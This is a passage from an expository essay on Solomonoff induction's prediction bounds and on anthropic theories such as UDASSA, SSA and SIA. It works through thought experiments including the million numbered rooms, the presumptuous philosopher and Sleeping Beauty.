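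A larger unit of data can supply much more. Chernov and colleagues imagine a sequence in which every item is the same random-looking picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel. The picture contains about 6.3 million bits, so the limit on the total allows about 6.3 million mistakes. But any sensible predictor would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. They therefore prove a separate limit on the surprise still to come. After a record x, it is at most

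K(source, given x) + K(length of x) + a constant.

If an observer's record already reveals her location, she has little left to learn about it, so the first term is smaller. The second term is a small penalty, at most about 28 bits for a million-bit record. Chernov and colleagues show that this penalty can't always be avoided, but they also prove a finer limit that doesn't grow with the record's length for typical records.

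### Locations that the data reveal late

In the example with random-looking streams, the observer makes nearly all her mistakes in the first 20 or so bits. The general limit applies only to the total number of mistakes, and some locations first produce a long run of uninformative data.

Suppose a flash of light travels along a row of 2^20 positions, one position per second. Each observer sees darkness, then one flash, then darkness again. An observer at position 600,000 waits almost a week for the flash. Each dark second eliminates one position, but all of them together add only 1.2 bits of surprise. The flash adds the other 18.8 bits, because about 449,000 positions are still possible and the flash reaches only one of them at that second. Her total surprise is 20 bits, although she would be wrong only once if she guessed darkness every second.

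The universal prior gives a similar result. Chernov and colleagues consider a sequence that changes from zeros to ones after l zeros, and show that the surprise at the change is at least about K(l) bits. So although the total prediction error is finite, there is no useful general bound on the error at a particular time.

The flash also shows a weakness in choosing just one hypothesis. Suppose the observer keeps only the shortest pair (q, s) that fits her record, all the addresses have the same length, and she breaks ties by taking the lowest-numbered position. When the flash doesn't reach her in the first second, she assumes she is at position 2 and predicts a flash in the next second. If she is actually at position 600,000, she makes 599,999 wrong predictions before the flash arrives, each of which eliminates only one hypothesis. An observer who averages over all the positions predicts darkness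 each time.

Chernov and colleagues note that methods that pick a single best hypothesis have exponentially worse guarantees for this reason. Hutter accepts that his selection rule can fail in this way, though he thinks it rarely does in practice. His remedy is to keep every theory that fits the data and weight each one by its length, as Solomonoff induction does.

Poor feedback can make the search just as long. If the observer saw no stream and could only name a position and learn whether it was correct, she might have to try all 2^20 positions. The address would still contain 20 bits, but each wrong guess would eliminate only one possibility.

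### Laws that involve chance

If the data include coin tosses, even someone who knows the laws and her exact location gets one bit of surprise from each toss, so her total surprise has no limit. But we can still put an upper limit on the extra surprise a predictor gets from not knowing the laws or the location.

Let μ be the true probability law for the observer's data. Then K(μ) is at most the combined length of the programs for the physics and the locator, plus a constant. For any record she gets, its surprisal under the universal prior exceeds its surprisal under μ by at most K(μ) bits plus a constant. The address again adds a fixed amount to this bound.

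In 1978, Solomonoff proved a limit on the errors in the probabilities themselves. In the form that Chernov and colleagues give, it is

the sum over all times t of E[(M0 − μ0)² + (M1 − μ1)²] ≤ K(μ) × ln 2.

Here M0 and M1 are the probabilities that the universal prior assigns to a 0 and a 1 at time t, and μ0 and μ1 are the true probabilities. E is the average over all the records that μ might produce, and ln 2 is about 0.69.

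If the laws and the address take 16,327 bits, the right-hand side is about 11,300. An error of 0.1 in both probabilities adds 0.02 to the sum. So, ignoring the constant, the predictor will on average be wrong by at least 0.1 on no more than about 566,000 bits of data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* says these limits extend easily to predictions several steps ahead.

The convergence theorem follows from this limit, but it allows rare exceptions. Chernov and colleagues mention that on some records the predictions keep oscillating around the true probabilities, even though these records pass the usual mathematical test for being typical of μ.

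A finite sum of squared errors doesn't limit the number of wrong guesses, since even a predictor that knows a coin is fair will guess about half the tosses wrong. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* therefore compares the universal predictor with an informed one that knows μ. It proves that if the informed predictor makes finitely many wrong guesses, so does the universal one. If the informed predictor makes infinitely many, the universal predictor's additional wrong guesses grow at most in proportion to the square root of the informed predictor's count so far.

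### How quickly the eye supplies the data

*How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006) measured how much information the retina sends to the brain. The researchers placed guinea pig retinas on an array of electrodes, showed them various kinds of motion in natural scenes, and recorded signals from the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. According to Live Science, they calculated that a guinea pig's 100,000 ganglion cells transmit about 875,000 bits per second. A human retina has about ten times as many ganglion cells, so they estimated its rate at roughly 10 million bits per second.

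At that rate, one eye transmits 327 bits in 33 millionths of a second, and it transmits the 16,327 bits for the laws and the address in less than two thousandths of a second. This rate assumes that human ganglion cells transmit about as much as a guinea pig's, but a tenfold error either way would hardly matter here.

A more serious problem is that most of what the eye transmits doesn't help to locate the observer. Much of it would be the same in many other places, or follows from what she saw a moment earlier. If only one bit in a million is informative, the eye supplies ten useful bits per second, so 327 bits still take only 33 seconds. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates about the same speed for human thought, based on the game Twenty Questions.

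These are the times at which the data become sufficient to identify a location, assuming that no other position would produce the same data. A person with sufficient data may still be unable to work out her location. To use the data fully, she would have to calculate what she would observe from every position in the universe and compare the results with her record, which nobody can do. For example, a traveller who opens her eyes in an unfamiliar city may almost at once have enough data to fix her coordinates, but still not know where she is.

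### Observers with identical data

Sense data can't distinguish between two locations whose observers have received exactly the same data. The data are equally probable at both locations, so Bayes's rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. If the locations' addresses have lengths L1 and L2, the odds under the universal prior start at about 2^(L2 − L1) to 1 in favor of the first and stay there for as long as the two observers' data agree.

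Azhar and colleagues make this precise for people, who can't examine the exact state of their own brains. They define an observer's *subjective state* at an instant as everything she believes about herself and her surroundings, including her memories, whether or not it is true. Two observers in the same subjective state may have different physical surroundings. One might be walking through a forest while the other is a brain in a vat, connected to a computer that feeds it the same experiences. Either observer could have complete descriptions of both the walker and the brain in the vat and still not know which description was of herself.

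The two observers may be one person at different times. Sleeping Beauty's memory loss makes her data on Tuesday the same as on Monday, so she can't work out which day it is from what she sees when she wakes. She could if there were a calendar on the wall.

The bits of an address that distinguish identical observers cause no prediction errors while the observers' records agree. In the automaton whose starting row repeats every 1,024 cells, an observer who knows the rule needs 20 bits to specify her column. But 1,024 columns would give her the same data, so her total surprise is only 10 bits. She never learns the other 10 bits, and doesn't need them to predict what she will see. The limit of Length(q) + Length(s) + c still holds, but it is higher than her actual surprise because the programs for all the duplicates contribute to M.

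Observers with identical records are a problem for prediction when they are about to see different things. Azhar and colleagues give an example from string theory, in which different regions of a very large universe have different kinds of vacuum. Many kinds may fit all our data so far but give different probabilities for the next experiment. To predict its outcome, physicists need to know how likely we are to be in each kind of region, and past data can't distinguish between regions that fit equally well. Müller's theory doesn't need to say which copy an observer is, because it uses only her present state. In the two-part picture, her forecast depends on how she divides her belief among the copies. If half of them are about to see a 0 and half a 1, she may still give 0 a higher probability, because the copies that will see it may have shorter addresses.

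## Unequal belief among identical observers

UDASSA accepts that some of these identical observers may be more probable than others. The name stands for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution is the universal prior, and the absolute self-selection assumption is that your chance of being a particular observer-moment is proportional to its weight.

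### Where the view came from

The computer engineer Wei Dai worked out the idea on the everything-list, a mailing list for people who took seriously the possibility that all universes exist. Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, compared four rules for the probability of an observer-moment:

| Probability is proportional to | Observer-moments in the same world | Dai's comment |
|---|---|---|
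| The universal prior of the string that encodes the observer-moment | Can be unequal | Depends less on who counts as an observer |
| The weight of the machine inputs that produce the string | Can be unequal | Same probabilities for the present, but may extend more easily to the future |
| The universal prior of the world | Equal | Worlds with vast numbers of observers would dominate |
| The universal prior of the world, divided by its number of observer-moments | Equal | May be easier to interpret |

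The two rules that treat everyone in a world equally are undefined if the world contains infinitely many observer-moments. UDASSA developed from the rules that apply the prior to the observer-moment itself.

Finney (2005) named the view in *UD + ASSA* and presented it as an ontology, the universal distribution, with a rougher epistemology. He pictured infinitely many universal machines running all possible programs. An object's weight is the fraction of these machines that print it, so he concluded that making more copies of an object increases its weight, even if the copies are exact.

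In April 2011, the computer scientist Paul Christiano independently reached the same view in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*. He observed that people usually apply a simplicity prior to universes and then use some other method to count the observers inside them. He proposed applying the prior directly to experiences. Dai replied that this had been his main approach until he gave it up for *updateless decision theory* (UDT), and Christiano added a note crediting Dai.

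### Why Dai gave it up

Dai argued against UDASSA in two messages in September 2007, before he developed UDT, and later republished them in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In his example, a mad scientist has scanned your brain and is running you as a computer simulation. The scientist rolls a fair ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9, and asks you whether it came up 0. If you answer correctly, he will support your family. But if the die came up 0, he makes 90 more copies of you before you answer. The simulations are identical and deterministic, so all the copies give the same answer.

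Suppose each result of the roll occurs in a different universe. Then there are 91 copies of you in the universe where the roll is 0 and one in each of the other nine. If every copy has the same weight, the probability that you are in the universe with the 0 is 0.91. But Dai would answer "no", because that supports his family in nine universes instead of one, and the number of copies makes no difference to his family.

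One reader replied that the universal prior doesn't give 0.91. Picking out one of 91 copies takes about 6.5 extra bits, so all the copies together have only the weight of one person, and the probability stays at 0.1. The reply is correct if the locator finds the group and then numbers its members. But if the locator uses coordinates, each copy's address has the same length however many copies there are, so copying adds weight, as Finney assumed.

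Another reader accepted the 0.91 but pointed out that the scientist pays once per universe, not once per copy, so "no" can still be the better answer. That seems right, but it supports Dai's conclusion, because the person decides without using the 0.91. Dai concluded that a decision should depend on the weights of the outcomes it affects rather than the weight of one's own observer-moment. He suggested that people confuse these weights because the two are strictly proportional as long as nobody can copy minds.

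Dai also rejected the universal prior as an objective measure. There are infinitely many universal machines, and he saw no reason to consider any one of them the correct choice. Computation is also only a small part of mathematics, so the prior leaves out much that might exist. He tried a measure that weights a set by the length of its description in a formal set theory, but he then had to choose a set theory. Some conceivable things would still be missing, such as a device that could decide the truth of every statement about sets. Once he had given up the self-selection assumption, he no longer needed an objective measure, since the weights could express how much a person cares about different outcomes.

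An agent that follows UDT considers what would happen if every instance of its reasoning led to the same choice, and makes the choice with the best consequences. It doesn't first work out which observer it probably is. Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, described an imaginary oracle that works this way, six years before he argued against UDASSA.

### A million numbered rooms

Critics of UDASSA use a thought experiment to show how unequal the weights can be. God creates a million men called Joe and puts them in identical white rooms, with doors numbered 1 to 1,000,000 on the outside. All the Joes have the same experiences, so none of them can tell which room he is in.

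Suppose the shortest program for a Joe's data consists of the physics of his world, an instruction to extract the observations of the man in the room whose number follows, and that number in binary. If the part that describes the world is separable from the part that locates the Joe, the programs for different Joes differ only in the room number.

The machine in this example picks each symbol of its program at random from 0, 1 and a marker that ends the program, so each extra digit divides the weight by 3 instead of 2. Room 1 takes one binary digit and room 10 takes four (1010), so a Joe is 3^3 = 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10. Room 1,000,000 takes 20 digits, which makes it over a billion times less likely than room 1.

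| Rooms | Binary digits | Probability of each room | Probability of the whole row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 to 3 | 2 | 11% | 22% |
| 4 to 7 | 3 | 3.7% | 15% |
| 8 to 15 | 4 | 1.2% | 10% |
| 16 to 1,000,000 | 5 to 20 | 0.4% or less | 20% |

Fifteen of the million Joes share 80 per cent of the probability. SSA and SIA would both give each Joe one chance in a million.

The universal prior gives a weight to a string of data, and all the Joes have the same string. Each Joe's share of that weight comes from the programs that extract the data from his room. The shares affect predictions when the Joes are about to step outside and look at their doors. Solomonoff induction then gives each Joe a one-third probability of seeing a 1, although only one of the million will.

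They also affect bets. Suppose you wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking, and you care only about the waking you are having now. Room 2 is 10 in binary, so you are three times as likely to be in room 1. Someone offers you $30 if you are in room 1, provided that you pay $70 if you are in room 2. Your expected gain is

0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5,

so you accept. But you have the same reasons in both rooms, so you accept in both, and the two wakings together lose $40. If the doors had the numbers 0 and 1 instead, each number would take one digit, the odds would be even, and you would refuse the same bet.

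A defender could reply that the combined loss is irrelevant because each observer cares only about her own money. But anyone in room 2 who reasons this way will always lose $70, and her only evidence that room 1 was likelier was the length of its number.

### What the extra weight could mean

The Joes are physically identical and equally real, so if consciousness depends only on physical structure, Joe 1 can't be more conscious than Joe 10. Yet the weights are what we would expect if souls were assigned to rooms at random and each soul were 27 times as likely to go to room 1 as to room 10. It is hard to see why the number of digits in a room's number should make this difference.

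Real locations raise the same difficulty. *UDASSA*, a wiki page about the theory, considers two people on Earth, one of whom is nearer to some natural origin for coordinates. If the nearer person's address is k bits shorter, she has 2^k times the other's weight, although neither feels more real than the other. A person's weight could even change as she walked around a park.

In *consciousness based on information or computation?* (1999), an everything-list thread that Dai started, Finney imagined spending half his days with a big brain and half with a small one. He asked whether he should be puzzled on the small-brain days if the big brain had more weight. Dai replied that perhaps he should, but that nobody can directly experience their own weight. Dai thought the weights could explain why you are one person and not another, but that you couldn't draw new conclusions from them, because you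 already know who you are. In a passage that Finney quoted, Dai compared this to a card game after the deal, when you can see your hand and no longer need to know the odds of getting it. The comparison doesn't apply to the Joes, who haven't seen their numbers and are using the weights to guess them.

The size of the inequality also depends on an arbitrary choice of machine. On a binary machine that reads room numbers in the Elias gamma code, room 1 takes one bit and room 10 takes seven, so the ratio is 64 instead of 27. If the machine read decimal digits, rooms 1 to 9 would all be equally likely. Changing machines can alter description lengths by hundreds of bits, so another machine could make room 10 likelier than room 1.

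A reader of Christiano's post asked whether experience could refute the theory. "Ten heads" is a simpler description than a mixed sequence of heads and tails, so if simpler experiences have more weight, shouldn't we see ten heads more than once in 1,024 tries? Christiano answered that the shortest description of a person still consists of a universe and her place in it, to which we must add the results of the tosses. Ten heads might be slightly more probable because it is easy to describe, but this is also true in Solomonoff induction.

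If observers who take fewer bits to specify are more probable, the effect would still be hard to notice. Suppose that a different observer sees each possible sequence of 1,000 coin tosses, and that specifying a typical observer takes 1,000 bits. If specifying the one who sees all heads takes only 30 bits, she is 2^970 times as probable as a typical observer. But there are so many others that you would still have only about one chance in a billion of being her.

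### Infinitely many Joes

Some inequality is unavoidable if the row of rooms never ends, because infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1. Dai (1999), in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, concluded that a universe may contain infinitely many observers, but he couldn't be equally likely to be each of them.

If an observer assigns unequal probabilities to rooms in an infinite row but equal ones to rooms in a row of a million, she can't say whether room 1 is likelier than room 2 until she knows whether the row ends, perhaps billions of light years away. Critics of UDASSA concede that this would be arbitrary. They answer that other theories of self-location can also use unequal probabilities for infinite populations, so infinity isn't a reason to adopt UDASSA in particular.

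The argument from infinity also doesn't determine how unequal the probabilities should be. We could divide half the probability equally among the first trillion rooms, a quarter among the next trillion, and so on. The total would be 1, and the first million Joes would all be equally likely.

The real weights could be much less equal than these, although a defender of UDASSA might hope otherwise because nobody thinks the shortest locator really reads numbers on doors. A locator on a binary machine could instead count the million rooms and then read exactly 20 bits, which would give every Joe the same weight. But the locator that reads a self-delimiting number would still contribute to the total, and it needs only one bit for Joe 1. To reduce his advantage to a factor of two, the counting locator's instructions would have to be 19 bits shorter than the other's, even though it must also count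 the rooms. Any other property that makes some Joes easier to specify would have a similar effect, because every bit it saves doubles the weight.

### The unknown shortest locator

UDASSA's answer to any question depends on the shortest locators, and nobody knows what they are. An intentionally absurd example illustrates the problem. God tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, creates ten identical people in a row of ten rooms. The rooms are numbered with the first ten primes from left to right and contain increasingly large hats from right to left. A pigeon sits on every second hat singing a Britney Spears song, with the songs getting less and less popular. The third pigeon from the right will one day invent artificial general intelligence. If the coin lands tails, God creates ninety rooms like these, but the pigeons' neurons are gold and twice as thick.

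If the coin lands heads, SSA and SIA both give you a 10 per cent chance of being the person one pigeon to the right of the future inventor, regardless of hats or pigeons. Under UDASSA, the chance depends on which of these details allows the shortest locator. If the locator uses room numbers, the leftmost person is 27 times as likely as the rightmost on the three-symbol machine, because 29 (11101 in binary) is three digits longer than 2 (10), and each extra digit divides the probability by three. If the locator searches for the smallest hat, the rightmost person is the most likely. Under UDASSA, the probability of heads also depends on the locator, and could match SIA's 1/10, SSA's 1/2 or neither.

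Ignorance may solve part of this problem. Suppose you are sure that one of the ten people has a probability of 91 per cent and the others have 1 per cent each, but you have no idea who the favoured person is. Your probability of being any particular one of them is then

(1/10) × 91% + (9/10) × 1% = 10%.

A small suspicion about the locator changes your probabilities only slightly. Suppose ten rooms are numbered 1 to 10, and you think there is a 1 per cent chance that the shortest locator reads the numbers as in the earlier example. On that hypothesis, room 1 has probability 45 per cent and room 10 has 1.7 per cent. If you otherwise treat the rooms equally, your overall probabilities are 10.35 per cent for room 1 and 9.92 per cent for room 10, so the ratio between them falls from 27 to 1.04.

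This makes UDASSA much less strange in practice, but it also means the theory adds very little. The near-equality comes from ignorance, so someone who had never heard of the universal prior would reach it too. Critics argue that a rough calculation of what a medical test shows is a simplified version of what an ideal reasoner would do, but that guessing at the shortest locator doesn't simplify Solomonoff induction in the same way, because it doesn't involve searching through programs.

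Ignorance is also less helpful where there is no natural default. If the row of rooms is infinite, a Joe can't assign equal probabilities to all of them, and his ignorance gives him no basis for choosing unequal ones. People who already have opinions about these cases may be tempted to imagine whichever locator supports those opinions.

### Weights as care

Dai suggested that weights might express how much we care about outcomes, which offers another way to defend the inequality. On this interpretation, you give more weight to Joe 1's interests without being more likely to be him, so nobody has to explain how the number on a door could affect that probability. Christiano also wanted the weights for making choices. He thought he had preferences between probability distributions over experiences, and he needed a distribution over observer-moments to apply those preferences.

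Critics reply that this replaces a metaphysical puzzle with a moral one. In their example, someone gives Joe 1 a lollipop instead of saving Joe 100's arm. On the three-symbol machine, Joe 1 has 729 times the weight of Joe 100, so the choice would be right only if losing an arm were less than 729 times as bad as missing a lollipop. But Joe 1 has more than a billion times the weight of Joe 1,000,000, so giving Joe 1 the lollipop would probably be right even if Joe 1,000,000 lost an arm as a result. This looks like favouring people because of their hair colour. Joe 1,000,000 would suffer just as much as anyone else, and if you turned out to be him, you would regret having agreed to the policy.

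Someone who treats the weights as measures of how much they care doesn't have to accept this result. Dai pointed out that human values are complicated, so these weights needn't match the universal prior exactly. A person could therefore care equally about all million Joes, but then her values would determine the weights instead of the lengths of the locators.

### A computer that splits in two

Christiano found UDASSA attractive partly because of a problem about counting simulated minds. Dai had raised a similar problem in 1999. Two computers that independently run the same conscious program should count twice as much as one, but it is unclear how much a second computer adds if it only copies the first one's state after every step.

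In Christiano's version, a computer two atoms thick is running a simulation of you. Someone splits it into two computers, each one atom thick, and both keep running the simulation. If the thick computer counted only as much as one of the thin ones, splitting it would double your weight, but it is hard to say when this would happen. The two layers might already have been able to run independently before the split. Or the two computers might keep comparing their states after the split and destroy themselves if they ever differed, which could make them seem like a single computer.

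UDASSA avoids the problem by giving the thick computer twice the weight of a thin one. In his first post, Christiano explained that splitting the computer doubles the number of copies, but specifying each copy takes more bits, which cancels the increase. One extra bit is enough to say which half is meant, so each thin computer has half the thick computer's weight. He later explained the same result by counting descriptions. The thick computer has one description for each of its two layers, and each thin computer has one, so there are two before and after the split.

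As a result, physically different computers can receive different weights even if they run the same program. *Re: Qualia and the Galactic Loony Bin* (1999), a reply to Dai, had already objected that his approach violates a standard premise of computational theories of mind, that what the computer is made of doesn't matter. Christiano considered this dependence on hardware an advantage, because his earlier way of counting simulations had turned out to be inconsistent.

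Dai objected with another choice. Suppose you learn that you are running on a computer two atoms thick, and its owner offers to move you to one that is one atom thick. If you refuse, he will toss a coin and shut down the simulation if it lands tails. Moving halves your weight. Refusing gives you an even chance of keeping all of it or losing all of it, so your expected weight is also half. UDASSA therefore seems to imply that you should be indifferent, although you could not notice the move and the coin toss might end your existence. Finney had tentatively accepted a similar result, that uploading yourself to a very small, fast computer could be like taking a large risk of dying.

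Whether UDASSA has these consequences depends on the shortest locator. The thick computer gets double weight if the locator selects atoms or points in space, but not if it picks an item from a list of computers. A locator could also find the computer at an early stage and follow it through time. It would need an extra bit to choose between the halves after a split, but hardly any extra bits if the computer became thinner. The total weight would then stay the same through both the split and the thinning, so you could accept the owner's offer without losing anything.

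The original problem, that something morally important would happen at no definite moment, may also be less serious than Christiano thought. Many important changes have vague boundaries, such as the change from child to adult. Anyone who thinks consciousness depends on computation may have to accept some vagueness anyway, since it can be unclear which computation a physical object is carrying out.

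### Why you are an observer at all

A locator for a person's experiences has to extract them from an enormous, constantly changing collection of particles. Printing the history of a single quark seems to take far fewer instructions. If shorter locators are more likely, we need to explain why you are a person and not a quark.

Finney's restriction to objects similar to us in nature and complexity rules out quarks, but doesn't explain why we aren't quarks. *UDASSA* suggests that we might not need the restriction if we use the weights only to make decisions. The number 3 may have an enormous weight, but nobody cares what happens to it, so it doesn't affect any choice. This doesn't solve the puzzle about quarks, which is about what to expect rather than what to do.

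The fact that we have experiences doesn't support the theory, which seemed to make them unlikely. A committed supporter could conclude from this fact that experiences must be easier to extract than they appear, but that would be revising the theory to fit the observation.

SSA and SIA don't explain why you are an observer either. They assume that you are one and assign probabilities only to which observer you are. UDASSA is more exposed to the objection because it weights quarks and people on the same scale. Still, a low weight for your data isn't enough to refute UDASSA. Solomonoff induction gives a string of a million zeros far more weight than almost any record of a physical process, but nobody rejects it because the data aren't all zeros. The objection would be much stronger if a rival theory gave observers a high probability without assuming that you are one.

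One proposal in physics is that everything that exists is information and that observers are the largest class of it, because an observer can absorb and combine information from many sources. Ten pieces of information allow 2^10 = 1,024 different selections, and n pieces allow 2^n. If each selection corresponds to a possible observer, observers vastly outnumber the pieces of information they are made from, so a randomly chosen piece of information is probably an observer.

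But this argument gives every piece of information an equal chance of being chosen, whereas the universal prior gives less weight to those with longer descriptions. Specifying one of the 1,024 selections takes ten extra bits, which divides its weight by about 1,024. Together, the selections therefore have about as much weight as one object whose description is ten bits shorter. Observers could be by far the most numerous kind of information and still have less total weight than quarks.

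## Worlds with few, many and infinitely many observers

When we compare whole worlds, the one with more observers also does not always have more total observer weight. Suppose two theories of physics are equally simple and fit the data equally well, but one implies a much larger universe with many more copies of you. Under SIA, the additional copies are evidence for the larger universe. Under the universal prior, each copy needs its own locator, and whether the additional copies favor the larger universe depends on how long the locators are.

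### The presumptuous philosopher

In a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, physicists have narrowed the candidates for a theory of everything to two, T1 and T2, and nothing they know favours either. T1 implies a universe with a trillion trillion observers, and T2 implies one with a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because T2 is a trillion times as likely to be true as T1.

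The philosopher is applying SIA. If observers in her situation are equally common in both universes, T2 has a trillion times as many of them, and SIA multiplies its probability by that number. Suppose the physicists do the experiment anyway, and the result favours T1 with a one-in-a-million chance of error. The philosopher will still think T2 is a million times as likely as T1. Azhar and colleagues call such reasoning absurd, because a hypothesis could gain probability just by adding the assumption that it produces a colossal number of observers.

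SSA gives the philosopher no reason to prefer T2, since the same fraction of observers would be in her situation either way. But SSA can lead her to an equally presumptuous conclusion in a different case. Suppose the theories agree about observers on planets with one sun, but T2 adds a trillion times as many on planets with two. If the reference class includes all observers, she can conclude from seeing one sun that T1 is a trillion times as likely as T2. She can avoid this by leaving the observers with two suns out of the reference class, but then she has to justify leaving them out.

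### Numbering the copies

Suppose there is one copy of you in T1 and a trillion in T2, and the two world programs have the same length. T2 then supplies a trillion hypotheses about your data, one for each copy. Each of these also has to specify which copy you are, so it has less weight than the single hypothesis from T1. If the weights were equal, the universal prior would agree with SIA.

A tempting way to count these bits is to say that writing the number n in binary takes about log2 n bits, so copy n has 1/n of the weight of copy 1. The total for T2 is then

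1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10^12 ≈ 28.

T2 would be about 28 times as likely as T1, instead of a trillion times. Because the total grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, this ratio shrinks as both theories gain copies, even if T2 always has a trillion times as many. The ratio is about 10 with ten copies in T1 and ten trillion in T2, and only about 2 with a trillion in T1 and a trillion trillion in T2.

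The calculation is wrong because plain binary isn't self-delimiting. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, but Kraft's inequality caps the sum for a self-delimiting code at 1. Given that there are a trillion copies, a locator can assign each one a 40-bit index. The total is then 10^12 × 2^(−40), or about 0.91, compared with 1 for the single copy in T1, which needs no index. The remaining 9 per cent belongs to the 40-bit numbers that aren't assigned to any copy. A slightly better code would shorten about 100 billion of the indices to 39 bits and bring the total to exactly 1, so the additional copies would make no difference.

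The Elias gamma code gives a similar result, and it can be used when the number of copies is unknown. The first 20 rows of the code cover the numbers up to 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, and their weights add up to 1 − 2^(−20). So in a world with infinitely many copies of you, the first million or so carry all but a millionth of the weight.

| Copies of you | SIA | Plain binary (mistaken) | Indices of equal length | Elias gamma code |
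|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| A million | 1,000,000 | 14 | 0.95 | 0.999999 |
| A trillion | 10^12 | 28 | 0.91 | Almost exactly 1 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Infinite | No such code | 1 |

With the gamma code, a world with a trillion copies is twice as likely as a world with one, and further copies barely raise the probability. In Bostrom's original case, where even the smaller universe is enormous, the two theories are almost equally likely.

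T2 doesn't need to lose extra weight for containing so many people. A world program doesn't have to specify its population, and even a huge number can have a short description. If a short program can count the people in a universe, the description length of their number is at most the length of the world program plus that of the counting program. Numbers with long descriptions therefore need long world programs, which already have little weight.

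### Why density matters

The weights of all the locators for one world can't sum to more than 1, but a real person's total may be far below that limit. An address to the nearest metre and second takes 327 bits, so the copy at that address has a weight of only 2^(−327). A second copy in the same region would double the total, as SIA requires, and a vast number of further copies could be added in this way before the limit mattered.

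When locators are coordinates, your total weight in a world is the fraction of its addresses at which a locator would find your data. It depends on the density of copies rather than their number. If T2's universe is a trillion times as large as T1's and the copies are equally dense, an address in T2 takes 40 more bits, so each copy has about a trillionth of the weight. There are also a trillion times as many copies, so your total weight is the same in both worlds. If T2 instead packed a trillion times as many copies into a universe of the same size, it would have a trillion times the weight, and the presumptuous philosopher would be right to favor T2.

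Our observations limit how dense the copies can be, since we would notice a duplicate of the Earth next to our own. But we can't observe how far away the nearest duplicate is if it lies beyond the visible universe. Suppose one theory implies a duplicate in every thousand regions the size of the visible universe, and another implies one in every million. A locator that uses coordinates favours the first theory by a factor of a thousand, though no telescope could detect the difference. So coordinates don't remove all the presumptuousness.

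If the locator instead searches for everything that matches a description and picks one item by its index, your weight depends on how common your data are among the matches. Suppose the locator lists all observers. Increasing the numbers of observers like you and unlike you by the same factor doesn't change your weight, but adding only observers unlike you reduces it. SSA behaves the same way when its reference class contains everything on the list.

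Such a locator also reproduces the *doomsday argument*, which takes our early position in human history as evidence that there won't be many more people. If 10^11 people will ever live, a fixed-length index for each person takes 37 bits. If 10^14 will live, it takes 47 bits. The longer future therefore makes your data about a thousand times less probable. This difference disappears if the locator gives your birth rank in the Elias gamma code, because the codeword for the 60-billionth person is the same however many people come later. It also disappears if the locator gives your coordinates instead.

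SIA cancels the doomsday argument in another way, by favouring the longer future in proportion to its population. The physicist Ken Olum defended SIA partly for this reason. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, reply that his defence fails, but that one can reject SIA without accepting the doomsday argument.

### Sleeping Beauty

The same differences between locators divide opinion about Sleeping Beauty, who wakes on Monday and, if a fair coin lands tails, again on Tuesday. "Halfers" think that when she wakes she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew she would wake. "Thirders" think she should give it 1/3, because this could be any of three wakings and only one of them follows heads.

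Suppose that the programs for the two outcomes have the same length and differ only in what they use to locate her waking. Three simple locators give three different answers:

| What the locator uses | Weight of heads, Monday | Weight of tails, Monday | Weight of tails, Tuesday | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit for the day of the week | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| An index just long enough for the number of wakings | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
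| The number of the waking in the Elias gamma code | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 4/9 |

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a locator that specifies the day of the week needs one bit even when the coin lands heads. One value of that bit points to Tuesday, when Beauty is asleep, so it doesn't produce her data and heads loses half its weight. A locator that lists only the wakings needs no bits after heads, so heads keeps all its weight. Likewise, choosing a day at random gives heads a probability of 1/3, while choosing a waking at random gives 1/2.

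People who apply Solomonoff induction to the puzzle have therefore defended both answers. The universal prior includes all these locators, and the result depends mostly on the shortest. If the shortest one uses coordinates in space and time, Beauty should be a thirder. Such a locator works like giving the day of the week, because an address on Monday has the same length whichever way the coin lands.

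### Equal weights for the same subjective state

Azhar and colleagues are thirders too, and they argue for this without mentioning description length. Under their Principle of Self-Locating Indifference, you reason as if your present *observer-instant* (an observer at one particular time) were chosen at random, with equal weights, from all those in the same subjective state. To include every universe that a theory allows, they imagine an endless list of universes in which each kind appears with a frequency equal to its probability under the theory.

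For example, suppose that a theory gives universe A a probability of 1/3 and universe B a probability of 2/3. One person in A is in your subjective state, and she is about to have a heart attack. Two people in B are in that state, and one of them is about to have a heart attack. In a list of 3,000 universes, about 1,000 are of type A and 2,000 are of type B. They contain 5,000 people in your state, of whom 3,000 will have heart attacks, so your risk is 60 per cent. In general,

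P(event) = sum of P(U) × n_event(U) / sum of P(U) × n(U),

where both sums run over the possible universes U, n(U) is the number of observer-instants in your state, and n_event(U) is the number of those for which the event happens. If you weighted the universes only by their probabilities, without counting the people, your risk would be 67 per cent.

Their main argument for equal weights is that more observers will then be right. They borrow an example from the cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin, in which everyone at a conference wears a hat they can't see. People can look around and learn that 80 per cent of the hats are white. If everybody bets that their own hat is white, 80 per cent of them win, and after 20 conferences 99.7 per cent are ahead. If they bet at random, on average only half win each time.

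The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki objected that nothing selected us at random from the observers in the universe, so we aren't justified in reasoning as if something had. Azhar and colleagues reply with a thought experiment in which five clones wake in rooms numbered in the order of their creation. A random process also assigns each clone a second number from 1 to 5. A clone wins $10 for a correct guess and loses $1 for a wrong one, and the procedure repeats with clones of the clones. After 100 rounds, 99.77 per cent of the clones are ahead, whether they bet on their room numbers or their random numbers. If they received both sequences without labels, they couldn't tell which was random.

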